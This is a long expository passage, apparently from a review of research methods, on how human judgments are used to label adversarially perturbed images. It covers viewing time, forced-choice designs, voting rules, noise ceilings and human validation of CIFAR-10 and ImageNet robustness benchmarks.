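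This result also casts doubt on Elsayed and colleagues' conclusion that their pictures fool people only when viewing time is limited. The effect persisted without a time limit, and the increase of 4.6 points was within the 4-to-9-point range for hurried viewers. The comparison is rough because the hurried subjects worked at the researchers' institute and saw three pairs of classes, while the untimed subjects were online workers who saw one.

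Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three experiments with much smaller perturbations, at ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, without masks, and chose the one that looked more like a named class. The pictures stayed on the screen until the participant answered. Eight of each person's 104 trials had an obvious answer, and the researchers excluded anyone who got too many of those eight wrong.

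| The two versions | People | Choices above 50% for the predicted picture (95% interval) | Possible alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat perturbed to be more cat-like, and the same cat perturbed to be less so | 389 | 3 to 5 points | One perturbation may sharpen the picture and the other blur it |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points | One version may look more distorted |
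| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points | People may interpret such a strange question differently |

Cats and trucks are used here as examples of several classes, including dogs, birds, bottles and clocks. The third experiment is the most convincing. In some blocks of trials, participants chose the more cat-like picture, and in others the more truck-like one. Their choices between the same two pictures changed with the question, which would not happen if they were just picking the sharper or less distorted picture. The design also addresses the objection about obscured details, because the photograph shows neither of the classes participants were asked about.

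Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the retinal layer in their original design was important for influencing people, but Veerabadran and colleagues found no reliable benefit from it in later experiments.

### Why a more cat-like omelette is still an omelette

At ε = 2, participants in the third experiment chose the predicted picture 52% of the time. A neural network not used to create the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. The human effect is weak. By the formula for forced choices, share correct = Φ(d′/√2), 52% corresponds to d′ ≈ 0.07, while a just-noticeable difference, conventionally set at 76% correct, has d′ = 1. Some participants probably did not pay attention on every trial, which pulls the share towards 50%, so the true influence may be somewhat larger.

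But even a share of 100% would not show that a label had changed. Everyone could agree which of two omelette pictures looks more like a cat and still call both omelettes. The two pictures share the same omelette, so the comparison depends only on how their perturbations differ. To label a single picture, a person weighs the slight resemblance to a cat against all the evidence for an omelette.

Veerabadran and colleagues also ran the direct check of asking people what a single picture shows, and they report relatively few errors even at ε = 16. The paired experiments therefore do not contradict the premise behind robust accuracy, that a small perturbation does not change the correct label. A classifier that calls the omelette a cat is still wrong, even if the perturbation also biases people slightly toward "cat".

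A bias that doesn't change the label could still matter. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the politician seem more trustworthy, and that a weak effect could add up over a large population. This is conjecture, because they tested only resemblance to animals and objects.

### How much the answer changes with viewing time

Other studies have varied viewing time without using adversarial perturbations. Benoni, Harari and Ullman (2020), in *What Takes the Brain so Long*, used minimal images, which are small, coarse fragments of a picture that people can only just recognise and that become unrecognisable with slightly more cropping or blurring. Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, used photographs of household objects in unusual settings. A mask followed the picture in every timed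 condition below.

| Study and pictures | Shorter view | Longer view | Unlimited view | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollikka and colleagues, upright objects | 90.2% (40 ms) | 98.0% (150 ms) | 98.0% | 50% |
| Ollikka and colleagues, unusual poses | 69.8% (40 ms) | 88.4% (150 ms) | 98.9% | 50% |
| Benoni and colleagues, whole objects | 73% (50 ms) | 99% (200 ms) | 100% | near 0% |
| Benoni and colleagues, minimal images | 18% (200 ms) | 60% (2,000 ms) | 69% | near 0% |
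| Kul and Wills, household objects | 86% (50 ms) | 92% (200 ms) | not tested | 10% |

An exposure long enough for one picture can be far too short for another. At 200 ms, people recognise nearly every whole object but fewer than one in five minimal images. *How hard are computer vision datasets* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) defines a picture's difficulty as the shortest exposure people need to classify it. The exposures ranged from 17 ms to 10 seconds, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

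Researchers have practical reasons for choosing exposures of 100 or 200 ms. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) chose 100 ms because people looking around naturally move their eyes every 200 to 250 ms, so the exposure fits within a single glance. On their pictures, people at 100 ms reached about 92% of their two-second accuracy. The table shows why we shouldn't assume a similar result for harder pictures.

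The length of time people see an image can determine whether they score higher than a model. Kul and Wills tested several image models on the same photographs as their 25 participants. One model, CoCa, scored about the same as people at 200 ms and higher than people at 50 ms, although the statistical evidence for the 50 ms difference was weak. Kul and Wills say that their 200 ms condition does not give an upper bound on human performance. Ollikka and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier claim that networks were catching up with people on distorted pictures, because that claim relied on human answers after 200 ms. In their own test of unusual poses, five image classifiers averaged 67.1%, about level with people at 40 ms and more than 30 points below people with unlimited time. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that handles both images and text, reached 97.7%.

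Equal scores do not mean that hurried people see as a classifier does. Ollikka and colleagues checked whether people and networks failed on the same pictures. Two observers who are each right 70% of the time will agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pictures by chance, counting a picture as agreement if both are right or both are wrong. The researchers therefore used a measure that subtracts chance agreement:

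κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The networks' errors agreed significantly more with each other's than with those of people who saw the images for 40 ms. The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, apparently because of its thin legs, while most people recognized it from its overall shape. People given so little time had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, but the networks could. Maniquet and colleagues tested whether adding feedback connections to networks would make their mistakes more like people's, and it did not.

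Brief viewing may also produce errors that longer viewing doesn't, so the answers can differ by more than added noise. *The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field* (2026) describes a tilt illusion under backward masking, at exposures of 10 to 100 ms, and connects it to blocked feedback. But viewing time doesn't matter equally for every perturbation. For perturbations computed from robust models, exposures between 100 and 800 ms gave similar results.

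### Were the hurried viewers really wrong?

The first version of the 2018 paper had the title *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*. The later title limits the claim to "time-limited humans", and the argument for that narrower claim has three premises:

1. The label that people give a picture with unlimited time is its true label.
2. The perturbation did not change that label.
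3. The perturbation caused some hurried viewers to give a different label.

If all three are true, those viewers made a mistake, and the perturbation caused it.

Premise 1 is easiest to test on pictures whose contents the experimenter knows independently. Ollikka and colleagues knew what their pictures showed because they made them from computer models of objects, and people with unlimited time were almost always right. Benoni and colleagues also knew what their minimal images came from, but participants named only 69% of them correctly, even without a time limit. Answers given with unlimited time are therefore a good guide to the truth for whole objects and a worse one for fragments. The premise is reasonable for the 2018 experiment, whose photographs showed ordinary animals and vegetables.

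It becomes harder to defend when the perturbation is strong enough to persuade unhurried viewers too. Elsayed and colleagues show an example, not used in their experiment, of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog and, once perturbed, looks like a dog even on long inspection. Everyone who says "dog" is wrong if the true label is what was originally photographed, but nobody has been fooled if it is the label unhurried viewers give the perturbed picture. Elsayed and colleagues use the unhurried label, which is why they admit that fooling people with unlimited time would require a better source of truth than human labelling.

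That admission applies to people with unlimited time as a group. An individual can still be wrong by the majority's standard, and the 13.5% error rate in the untimed test suggests that some were.

The original evidence for premise 2 was weak, because the only measurement of long viewing was the 13 emailed answers about one picture of a spider. Even if all 13 were right, the error rate among people in general could still be as high as about 21% for that picture, at the 95% confidence level, and a result for one picture doesn't show how people would do on the others.

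The later untimed test is better evidence. Since 86.5% of answers were correct, most of the perturbed cats and dogs must have kept their labels, but an average cannot show whether all of them did. The extra errors might be spread thinly over many pictures, or they might come from a few that most people now label differently. Premise 2 would be false only in the second case.

Premise 3 has the strongest support, from the flipped perturbations and the pictures with no right answer. It holds for the group but not for any particular error, because hurried viewers also make mistakes on unaltered photographs. The argument therefore supports the modest conclusion that the perturbations caused some additional mistakes among hurried viewers and probably a few among unhurried ones.

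### Choosing a viewing time for a purpose

A robustness benchmark tests whether a model is right about what a picture shows, so it needs labels from people who had unlimited time to look. If people saw each picture for only 63 ms, the benchmark would count their mistakes as correct answers, and those answers would change with the exposure time.

A self-driving car's label for a road sign should be judged against what the sign actually is, even if a human driver would have only a moment to read it. Answers given after brief viewing are relevant to a different question, whether a human driver would have read the sign in the time available. An experiment on that question should copy the driver's situation, in which several glances are often possible and no mask follows the sign. Benoni and colleagues found that people recognised 45% of minimal images after 200 ms without a mask and 18% with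 one.

A radiologist can usually study a scan at length, so labels from a short flash would understate what the radiologist can see. Even an unhurried label is only a substitute for knowing whether the patient has a tumour. If a biopsy has settled that question, its result should take precedence over the radiologist's label, but there is usually no such independent evidence for a perturbed photograph of a cat.

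Researchers sometimes need the answer people give after a brief look. To study whether altered pictures mislead people who scroll past them, a researcher should measure what those people believe after a glance, then judge whether they were misled by comparing that with the label given under unlimited viewing. The same distinction applies when people rate written answers with limited time to read them.

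## How answer options, voting rules and disagreement shape the human label

People can disagree about a picture even when they have unlimited time to look at it. The labelling oracle O(x) always returns one answer, but in a real study, researchers collect answers from several people and have to turn them into one label. They choose who the raters are, which answers to offer, whether to include "unclear", and how to combine the votes. Any of these choices can change the label given to the same picture.

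### Who answers, and what they may say

In *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023) studied 10,668 pairs of a picture and a label, such as "bird", "muffin" or "nurse". Ten entrants in a public contest collected the pairs by looking for pictures a machine might mislabel, so the pairs are harder than average. In the first task, 19 raters from the United States, India and Canada judged each pair. For the label "bird", they could answer "Bird", "Not Bird" or "Unable to tell". In the second task, a different group saw 8,326 of the pairs with a machine's answer and said whether the machine was right.

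The researchers accepted an answer if at least 66% of the raters gave it. Across both tasks, 40.3% of the pairs were a clear yes, 21.2% were a clear no, and 38.5% were ambiguous. In the first task, "Unable to tell" was the most common answer for about 2,000 pairs. Sometimes the picture lacked the necessary information. For example, people in white coats may be physicians, or they may have another job that requires a lab coat.

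Of the pairs that appeared in both tasks, 35.8% got a different result in the second. Nearly all moved into or out of the ambiguous group, and only 15 switched between a clear yes and a clear no. For one picture, 63% of raters in the first task could not tell whether it showed a bird, but 93% in the second task said it did. Parrish and colleagues attribute such changes to how each task framed the question. But the second task also had different raters, and fewer of them, so some pairs near the 66% threshold would have crossed it by chance.

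The raters' country also affected their answers. For another picture, 92% of American raters accepted the label "bird", while 86% of Indian raters were unsure. This one example is weak evidence because each task had only seven raters per picture from each of these countries, but country also had an effect in a statistical model of all the ratings.

Researchers can also select raters by their earlier answers. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) generated pictures and visibly altered features such as shape and texture. Five judges voted on whether each unaltered picture showed its intended class, and the majority rejected more than a quarter of the pictures. Only the judges who had accepted a picture then voted on its altered copy.

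This procedure excludes people who didn't see a volcano in the original, so a "no" vote on the copy is more likely to be a response to the alteration. However, it can leave as few as three voters, and a group of four can tie. The remaining voters have also just said that the original was a volcano, which may make them more likely to accept the copy.

### Three labels from the same ten answers

Suppose ten raters must call a blurry picture either a dog or a cat, and must also say whether they are guessing, hesitating or certain. Six answer "dog", three of them guessing and three hesitating. Four answer "cat", all of them certain. The label depends on the voting rule:

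| Rule | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality: the most common answer wins | 6 votes to 4 | dog |
| 70% rule: an answer needs at least 70% of the votes | 60% is too few | none |
| Confidence-weighted: a guess counts 1, a hesitating answer 2 and a certain answer 3 | dog: 3×1 + 3×2 = 9; cat: 4×3 = 12 | cat |

A model that answers "dog" is right under the first rule and wrong under the third. The second rule gives the picture no label, and a study that leaves out such pictures tests models only on clearer ones.

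Adding an "unclear" option could change the result again. If the three guessers chose it, the count would be four for "cat", three for "dog" and three for "unclear". "Cat" would then win under plurality, although nobody had changed their mind about the picture.

Ten raters are also too few to show what people in general would say. If the population were evenly split between "dog" and "cat", ten random raters would still divide 6 to 4 or more unevenly about 75% of the time. They would divide 7 to 3 or more unevenly 34% of the time, so the 70% rule would label a third of such pictures. With 40 raters, it would label less than 2% of them.

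Published studies use all three kinds of rule. Tramèr and colleagues required 70% agreement to count a digit's label as changed, but used the plurality answer to score models. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked picture as valid if two of four raters, one of them the language model GPT-4, named the original class, or if one human did so with high confidence. Researchers who combine several people's preferences to train a reward model must also choose a rule.

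### What a forced choice can show

A forced choice makes people pick one of the offered answers, even if none seems right. It can reveal things that people cannot report. Some patients with damage to the brain's visual cortex cannot say which way a line is oriented, but choose correctly between "horizontal" and "vertical". A forced choice can also produce answers that nobody would have given unprompted.

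Fooling images look like meaningless patterns to people, but a classifier confidently assigns them to a class. The 2015 study that introduced many of these images called some "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested that claim in eight experiments with 1,800 online participants.

In the first experiment, participants saw 48 fooling images, each with two labels. One label came from AlexNet, an influential image classifier, and the other was chosen at random from the rest of the set. Participants guessed which label the machine had given, and they were right 74% of the time. In later experiments, the options were AlexNet's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel", or all 48 labels at once. In one experiment, participants labeled the image themselves instead of guessing the machine's answer. In another,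 they saw altered digits and guessed which wrong digit the machine had given.

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants did better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often participants agreed with the machine on average.

| Images and options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Score from guessing |
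|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static, pick one of eight to match a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine wrong digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
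| Photographs with a small altered patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The first column of percentages is easy to misread because participants needed very few matches to count as above chance. In the tests with 48 labels, a participant counted after matching AlexNet on just two of the 48 images, and so did half of those with exactly one match. Someone choosing at random has a 36.4% chance of no matches, (47/48)⁴⁸, and a 37.2% chance of exactly one, which leaves 26.4% for two or more. Adding half of the 37.2% means that 26.4% + 18.6% = 45% of participants choosing at random would count as above chance. The actual figures were 88% and 90%, so people were not just guessing, but none of the 335 participants in those two tests matched AlexNet on even half of the images.

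Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, each with about 200 people. In the first, they offered four labels for each of ten of the fooling images. One group chose between AlexNet's label and three random ones, and agreed with AlexNet 49.8% of the time. The other group chose between AlexNet's label and three that the researchers had picked because they shared some visible feature with the image. For example, AlexNet classified an image with a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano, so the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement in this group was 28.5%, a small but statistically significant difference from the 25% expected from guessing.

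The researchers chose these alternatives by eye to make the task hard, so a low score is partly a result of that choice. But people would still recognise a volcano in a clear photograph, so similar-looking alternatives would hardly lower agreement there. On the fooling images, participants apparently used colour or curvature to rule out labels.

Agreement also depended on the choice of image. For each of the same ten classes, Dujmović and colleagues had 100 people pick the fooling images that looked most and least like the class. When new participants chose among four labels, their agreement with the machine was well above chance for the images that looked most like the class and below chance for those that looked least like it, although the classifier was equally confident about both. In another experiment, the researchers made new static-like images, and agreement was at chance for every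 one. When people had similar-looking alternatives to choose from, they agreed with the machines slightly less often than chance, even on images that fooled at least nine of ten classifiers.

Zhou and Firestone can still claim that many fooling images are not totally unrecognisable, since average agreement was above the guessing rate in all eight of their experiments. In the published peer review of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, one reviewer, evidently Firestone, defended counting people by arguing that nobody can call a diet totally ineffective if 95% of dieters lose some weight, even if most lose very little. The reviewer added that Nguyen, the lead author of the 2015 study, had conceded that the original phrase might have been an overstatement.

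Dujmović and colleagues can claim that this agreement is modest, depends heavily on the images and answer options, and does not show that people recognise what the classifier reports. Zhou and Firestone partly accept the last point. They doubt that participants spontaneously recognised most of the images, and they distinguish looking like an object from appearing to be that object, as when a cloud looks like a dog but nobody takes it for one.

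Testing robustness requires knowing what people think an image shows. None of these experiments let people answer that an image showed nothing recognisable (⊥), so none measured how often that was the correct label.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, defends restricting people's answers in comparisons with machines. A classifier has to choose from a fixed list, while people can usually say whatever they like, so their answers may differ even if they process the picture in similar ways. Giving people the same list makes the comparison fairer. That justifies a forced choice for comparing how people and machines see, but not for setting the correct answer, which may be missing from the machine's list.

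### Pictures that split two robust classifiers

A forced choice between two labels works well for testing which of two models better matches human judgments. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes creating pictures that two models classify differently and asking people to label them. Each answer can match at most one model, so it is evidence against at least one, and researchers do not need to know the correct label in advance.

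Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to robust classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four high-performing ImageNet models, all trained to resist perturbations of up to 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. For each picture, they assigned one class, A, to a model f and another class, B, to a model g. They then searched for a picture x that minimised

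L(x) = −log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

Here f(A | x) and g(B | x) are the probabilities that f assigns to class A and g assigns to class B. L approaches zero only if both approach 1, so a low value means that the two models assign high probability to different classes.

The search adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, instead of editing pixels. Earlier attempts to make pairs of robust models disagree by editing pixels had often produced pictures that people could not recognise. With BigGAN, all of the pictures contained object-like shapes, although some were ambiguous. There were six pairs of models, drawn from four models, and 56 ordered pairs of classes, drawn from eight classes that included lion, race car and container ship. Reznik and colleagues used three pictures for each combination, or 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 in total.

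Sixty people judged 168 pictures each with no time limit, and every picture received ten judgments. Participants chose between the two models' classes and marked each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing.

On the pictures designed to make them disagree with another model, the four classifiers matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. The majority answer of the other nine participants matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

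The design forces the four scores to average 50%, because if 70% of people side with one model on a picture, only 30% can side with the other. The average therefore doesn't measure how human-like robust models are as a group. The experiment could still have found that one model was much closer to people than the others. In Reznik and colleagues' simulation, a model that captured people's preferences scored 85.5% to 87.9% on its own pictures, which would have left the other three averaging about 38%. None of the four real models scored that far above the others.

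Seventeen other classifiers on the RobustBench leaderboard provide better evidence about robust models in general, because the researchers did not use them to make the pictures. Their scores could have been very low or very high, but they ranged from 60.7% to 73.2% and averaged 67.3%, while two participants who saw the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues left out close relatives of the original four models, but several of the 17 have architectures similar to those four. If they also share some of the original models' mistakes, this would pull their scores towards 50%, and the 14-point gap between the classifiers' average and the participants' agreement would partly reflect how the pictures were made.

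### The best score a model could get

A perfect model could not have scored 100% in this experiment, because it gives one answer per picture and people disagreed. The noise ceiling is the best agreement with people that a model could reach. If ten people split 6 to 4, a model can match at most six of them, or 60%. For a split of k to 10 − k, the best possible score is

max(k, 10 − k) / 10

This value averaged 88.1% over all 1,008 pictures. It is a slightly loose upper bound on the noise ceiling, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority used to predict it. Reznik and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 85.9% by predicting each person's answer from the majority of the other nine.

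With ten raters and two options, the two bounds differ only on pictures that split people 5 to 5. The upper bound gives half credit for these ties, but the lower bound gives none, because removing one person leaves a 5-to-4 majority for the other answer and the prediction is always wrong. The difference of 2.2 points therefore implies that about 4.4% of the pictures, or roughly 44, split people evenly.

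The models' average score of 67.3% is 32.7 points short of perfect agreement with people. About 12 of those points come from people disagreeing with each other, which sets the ceiling on a model's score. The remaining 21 or so are avoidable disagreement between the models and people.

The noise ceiling is higher than the 81.3% agreement between pairs of participants because a majority is more predictable than one person. When ten people split 6 to 4, the majority answer matches 60% of them, but two people picked at random agree 47% of the time (21 of the 45 pairs). A model could therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another and still score below the ceiling. The 17 models scored below both benchmarks.

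A high noise ceiling means that people answered consistently, but they may have been consistently wrong. The ceiling also depends on the answer options, because participants could not answer "neither" and may sometimes have agreed only on which of two poor labels was less bad. When participants rated themselves certain, the majority of the other raters predicted their answers 92.6% to 93.5% of the time, compared with 48.0% to 52.6% for the four original models. Guessing therefore cannot explain the mismatch between people and models, although even participants who were certain could only choose the better of two labels.

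These results do not refute any claim of robustness within a perturbation limit, because a generator produced the pictures and there were no originals to measure a change against. A classifier could have perfect robust accuracy at a limit of 4/255 and still label all 1,008 pictures differently from people.

Reznik and colleagues acknowledge this. They provide evidence against the broader idea that a model trained to resist small perturbations also learns to separate categories where people do. Among the 17 additional models, those with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people significantly more often, but a sample of 17 could easily miss a moderate relationship. All the models were built for the same ImageNet limit, so the result may not hold for other kinds of robustness.

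## How often small perturbations change what people see

Two studies tested whether a small change to a real photograph alters the label people give it, one using ImageNet and the other CIFAR-10. The generated pictures that robust classifiers disagreed on could not be used to test this because they were not made from real photographs. Both studies computed perturbations from classifiers trained to resist them, and in both, people often stopped giving the original label. However, the ImageNet perturbations were much larger than benchmarks allow, and the CIFAR-10 study had only three human raters.

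### Perturbations from ordinary and robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, questioned the common assumption that people are insensitive to every small change. They used four versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. One was ordinary, and the other three had gone through adversarial training with ℓ2 limits of 1, 3 and 10. For a photograph x of class y, their algorithm repeatedly updated a perturbation δ:

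δ ← Proj(δ + η·∇L(f(x + δ), y))

The loss L is high when the network f gives the original class a low probability. The gradient ∇L shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest, and η is the size of the step. Proj shrinks the perturbation if it exceeds the limit. The researchers replaced y with a chosen class and reversed the step to push the picture towards that class instead.

The researchers recruited 119 people through Mechanical Turk. Each picture appeared for 200 ms without a mask, and participants then chose among nine animal classes, such as dog, bird and crab, with no time limit. They corrected the scores slightly for inattention, which they measured with pictures of plain circles and triangles.

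The supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, adds a control with random noise. Every change in the table has an ℓ2 size of 30, and the robust network is the one trained with a limit of 3.

| Change to the photograph | What people answered |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 13.4% wrong, compared with 11.6% on unaltered photographs |
| Perturbation from the ordinary network, away from the original class | Almost no added errors |
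| Perturbation from the robust network, away from the original class | About 90% no longer gave the original class |
| Perturbation from the robust network, towards a chosen class | 60% gave the chosen class (guessing: 11%) |
| Blend with a photograph of the chosen class | The chosen class no more often than on unaltered photographs |

The 90% figure is weak evidence that people saw a different animal, because someone guessing among nine classes would miss the original 8/9 of the time, or 89%. The same result would appear if the perturbations had only made the pictures unrecognisable, and participants had no "unclear" option to separate the two cases. The 60% figure is better evidence. If a share t of answers came from seeing the chosen class and the rest were random guesses, then t + (1 − t)/9 = 0.60, so t = 55%.

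Participants also gave the researchers' chosen class in 55% of answers when the starting images were arbitrary photographs, including some from the internet, and in 70% when the starting images were pure noise. The forced choice probably inflated the 70% figure. Noise contains no animal to compete with the new one, so a faint resemblance to a bird could be enough to make "bird" the best available answer. The researchers note that the pictures made from noise were often unconvincing for some classes.

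Rushed viewing does not explain the results, because the perturbations worked about as well with 800 ms of viewing in a follow-up at an ℓ2 size of 20. But 800 ms is still a time limit, and the study did not collect labels from people with unlimited viewing time, which would settle what the perturbed pictures show.

The ordinary network's perturbations had almost no effect here, although more sensitive experiments have found that such perturbations can bias people's answers by a few percentage points. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) offer a possible reason in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*. For each of 200 photographs, they averaged 2,700 perturbations, computed from ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph on each of 270 ordinary networks. Participants shown only the averaged pattern, with its contrast raised, named the photograph's class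 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

Patterns from a single network looked like noise, and another classifier could identify their class no better than chance. Perturbations from ordinary networks may therefore contain traces of recognisable objects that are too noisy for people to use. Menn and colleagues showed people the patterns alone, so the 80.7% does not show that the perturbations would change how people label a photograph.

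### How large a change of 30 is

Gaziv and colleagues call 30 a low limit because random changes up to that size barely affect people's answers. For comparison, the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130. By the standards of robustness tests, however, a limit of 30 is high. Each picture has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values, or 150,528 values, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 30 changes all of them equally, each changes by

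30 / √150,528 = 0.077

On a scale of 0 to 255, this is about 20 levels. The usual ImageNet test allows changes of up to 4 levels, so its perturbations have an ℓ2 size of at most 4/255 × √150,528 ≈ 6.1, about a fifth of the limit in this experiment.

An ℓ2 limit also lets the algorithm concentrate the change in the pixels that matter most. With a limit of 30, it could turn 300 pixels from black to white, since each pixel has three color values and √(300 × 3) = 30. That is enough to draw a one-pixel-thick line longer than the picture is wide. An ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 rules out such a line because no color value may change by more than four levels.

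The 90% and 60% results therefore don't show that the standard ImageNet test contains many pictures whose labels have changed. Smaller perturbations may also change labels, but these results don't measure how often. The best of the four classifiers that generated the pictures in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* kept the right label on 62.3% of a 1,000-picture sample under AutoAttack at 4/255. To find out how many of its failures were real mistakes, researchers would have to show people those attacked pictures.

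### The CIFAR-10 pictures that beat a record model

Bartoldson and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 at the standard limit of 8/255. Under AutoAttack, their best model kept the original label on 7,371 of the 10,000 test pictures. This robust accuracy of 73.71% was a record when they published it in 2024. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of the other 2,629 pictures. They worked at their own convenience over several days, choosing one of the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. They then labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4 labelled the attacked pictures as a fourth rater.

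An adversarial image is invalid if the perturbation stops people from recognising its original class. The validity rule required two of the four raters, or one confident human, to name that class. Under this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. The invalid images made up 28% of the model's failures and 7.3% of the whole test set.

For 39% of the invalid pictures (about 284), most human raters gave the same wrong answer as the model. The researchers call these pictures "deceptive" because they appear to show an object of another class. In one example, a horse appears to have become a dog. The researchers call the remaining invalid pictures "ambiguous" because they show no clear object.

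The validity rule could make the count of 727 invalid pictures too low, because it accepts a picture when one person confidently sees a horse and the other two confidently see a dog. A majority rule would reject some of these pictures. The count could also be too high, because the rule doesn't require that people could recognise the unaltered picture. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and sometimes unclear, so a few of the 727 may have been unrecognisable before the attack.

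The raters also belonged to the team and knew the pictures had been attacked. Their count is good evidence that invalid pictures exist at the standard limit, but three raters are too few to establish the exact share. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of raters and put some of the pictures in an online quiz so that others could label them.

### What the estimate of human accuracy assumes

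Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the full set of attacked pictures. The raters averaged about 1,675 correct answers on the 2,629 pictures they saw, or 63.7%. The researchers added the 7,371 pictures that nobody had checked, on the assumption that people would label every one correctly:

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

People would probably label most of these pictures correctly, since the attacks had not changed the model's prediction. But people occasionally mislabel unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, and some attacks may have changed what people see without changing the model's prediction. If people were right on 98% of the unchecked pictures, the estimate would fall to 88.99%, and if they were right on 95%, it would fall to 86.77%. The published figure is therefore the highest estimate consistent with these raters' answers.

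The attacks also don't account for all of the 9.54-point shortfall. The raters' average accuracy was 25% lower on attacked pictures than on the unaltered versions. If this means percentage points, they were right on about 89% of the unaltered pictures and wrong on about 300, and those errors account for roughly 3 of the 9.54 points. The researchers' statement that about 10% of the attacked pictures no longer fit their labels is too strong. Their validity rule gives 7.3%, and even that may include pictures that were unclear from the start.

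People scored 90.46% on images that AutoAttack had perturbed to fool this particular model, so their score is not a robust accuracy in the sense used for models. An attack that could search for each person's weaknesses would presumably cause more errors. Bartoldson and colleagues make this point in a footnote, and it also applies to GPT-4, whose estimated score is 85.31%.

The researchers find support for a limit near 90% in a separate calculation. They trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the results. According to the formula, robust accuracy levels off at about 90% even with unlimited computing power and perfect training data. The agreement with the human figure is suggestive, but it could easily be chance, because the formula extrapolates far beyond any model they trained and the human figure depends on the assumption about the 7,371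 unchecked pictures.

### Why removing invalid pictures raises the model's score

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid pictures from the benchmark. This leaves 10,000 − 727 = 9,273 pictures. The model had failed on all 727, so its number of successes stays the same:

7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49%

The estimated human score rises to 96.46%. Based on the two human scores, the raters were right on only about 14% of the removed pictures, little better than the 10% expected from guessing.

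It is reasonable not to penalise a model for failing to see a horse that people can't see either. But the researchers looked for invalid pictures only among the model's failures. Its successes may include some too, such as a picture that people now call a dog and the model still calls a horse. That would be excessive invariance, and the benchmark counts it as a success. If k of the 7,371 successes are invalid, removing them as well gives

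(7,371 − k) / (9,273 − k)

| Invalid pictures among the successes | Share of successes | Model's score after removing all invalid pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79.49% |
| 200 | 2.7% | 79.04% |
| 727 | 9.9% | 77.74% |
| 2,038 | 27.6% | 73.71% |

In the last row, invalid pictures are as common among the successes as among the failures, and the gain disappears. This is an extreme case, because an attack that changes what people see will often change the model's answer too. A gain of several points is plausible, but 79.49% is the most favourable result this filter could give.

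Reusing the 9,273 pictures to compare models would create another bias. Suppose a second model also scores 73.71% on the full test set but keeps the original label on 363 of the 727 removed pictures. Its score on the reduced set would be (7,371 − 363) / 9,273 = 75.57%, almost four points below the first model's. The two models would look different only because the removed pictures were chosen from the first model's failures. AutoAttack also computes new perturbations for each model, so a picture that became invalid in the attack on one model may remain clear in the attack on another.

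A fairer test would show raters a random sample of each model's attacked pictures, including both those the model got right and those it got wrong, without revealing which were which. Researchers could then remove invalid pictures from both groups, or score the model against the raters' new labels. If the new labels gave the model credit for the 284 deceptive pictures, its score would rise to (7,371 + 284) / 10,000 = 76.55%, before subtracting any of the 7,371 correct answers that no longer matched the raters' labels.

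The standard benchmarks do not test altered pictures on people. Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit stronger attacks to RobustBench, especially where AutoAttack may have overestimated a model's robustness. This helps correct scores that are too high, but the benchmark has no similar check for scores that are too low because the perturbation has changed the correct label. Fazlija and colleagues' framework does test altered pictures on people, but it is meant for attacks without a norm limit.

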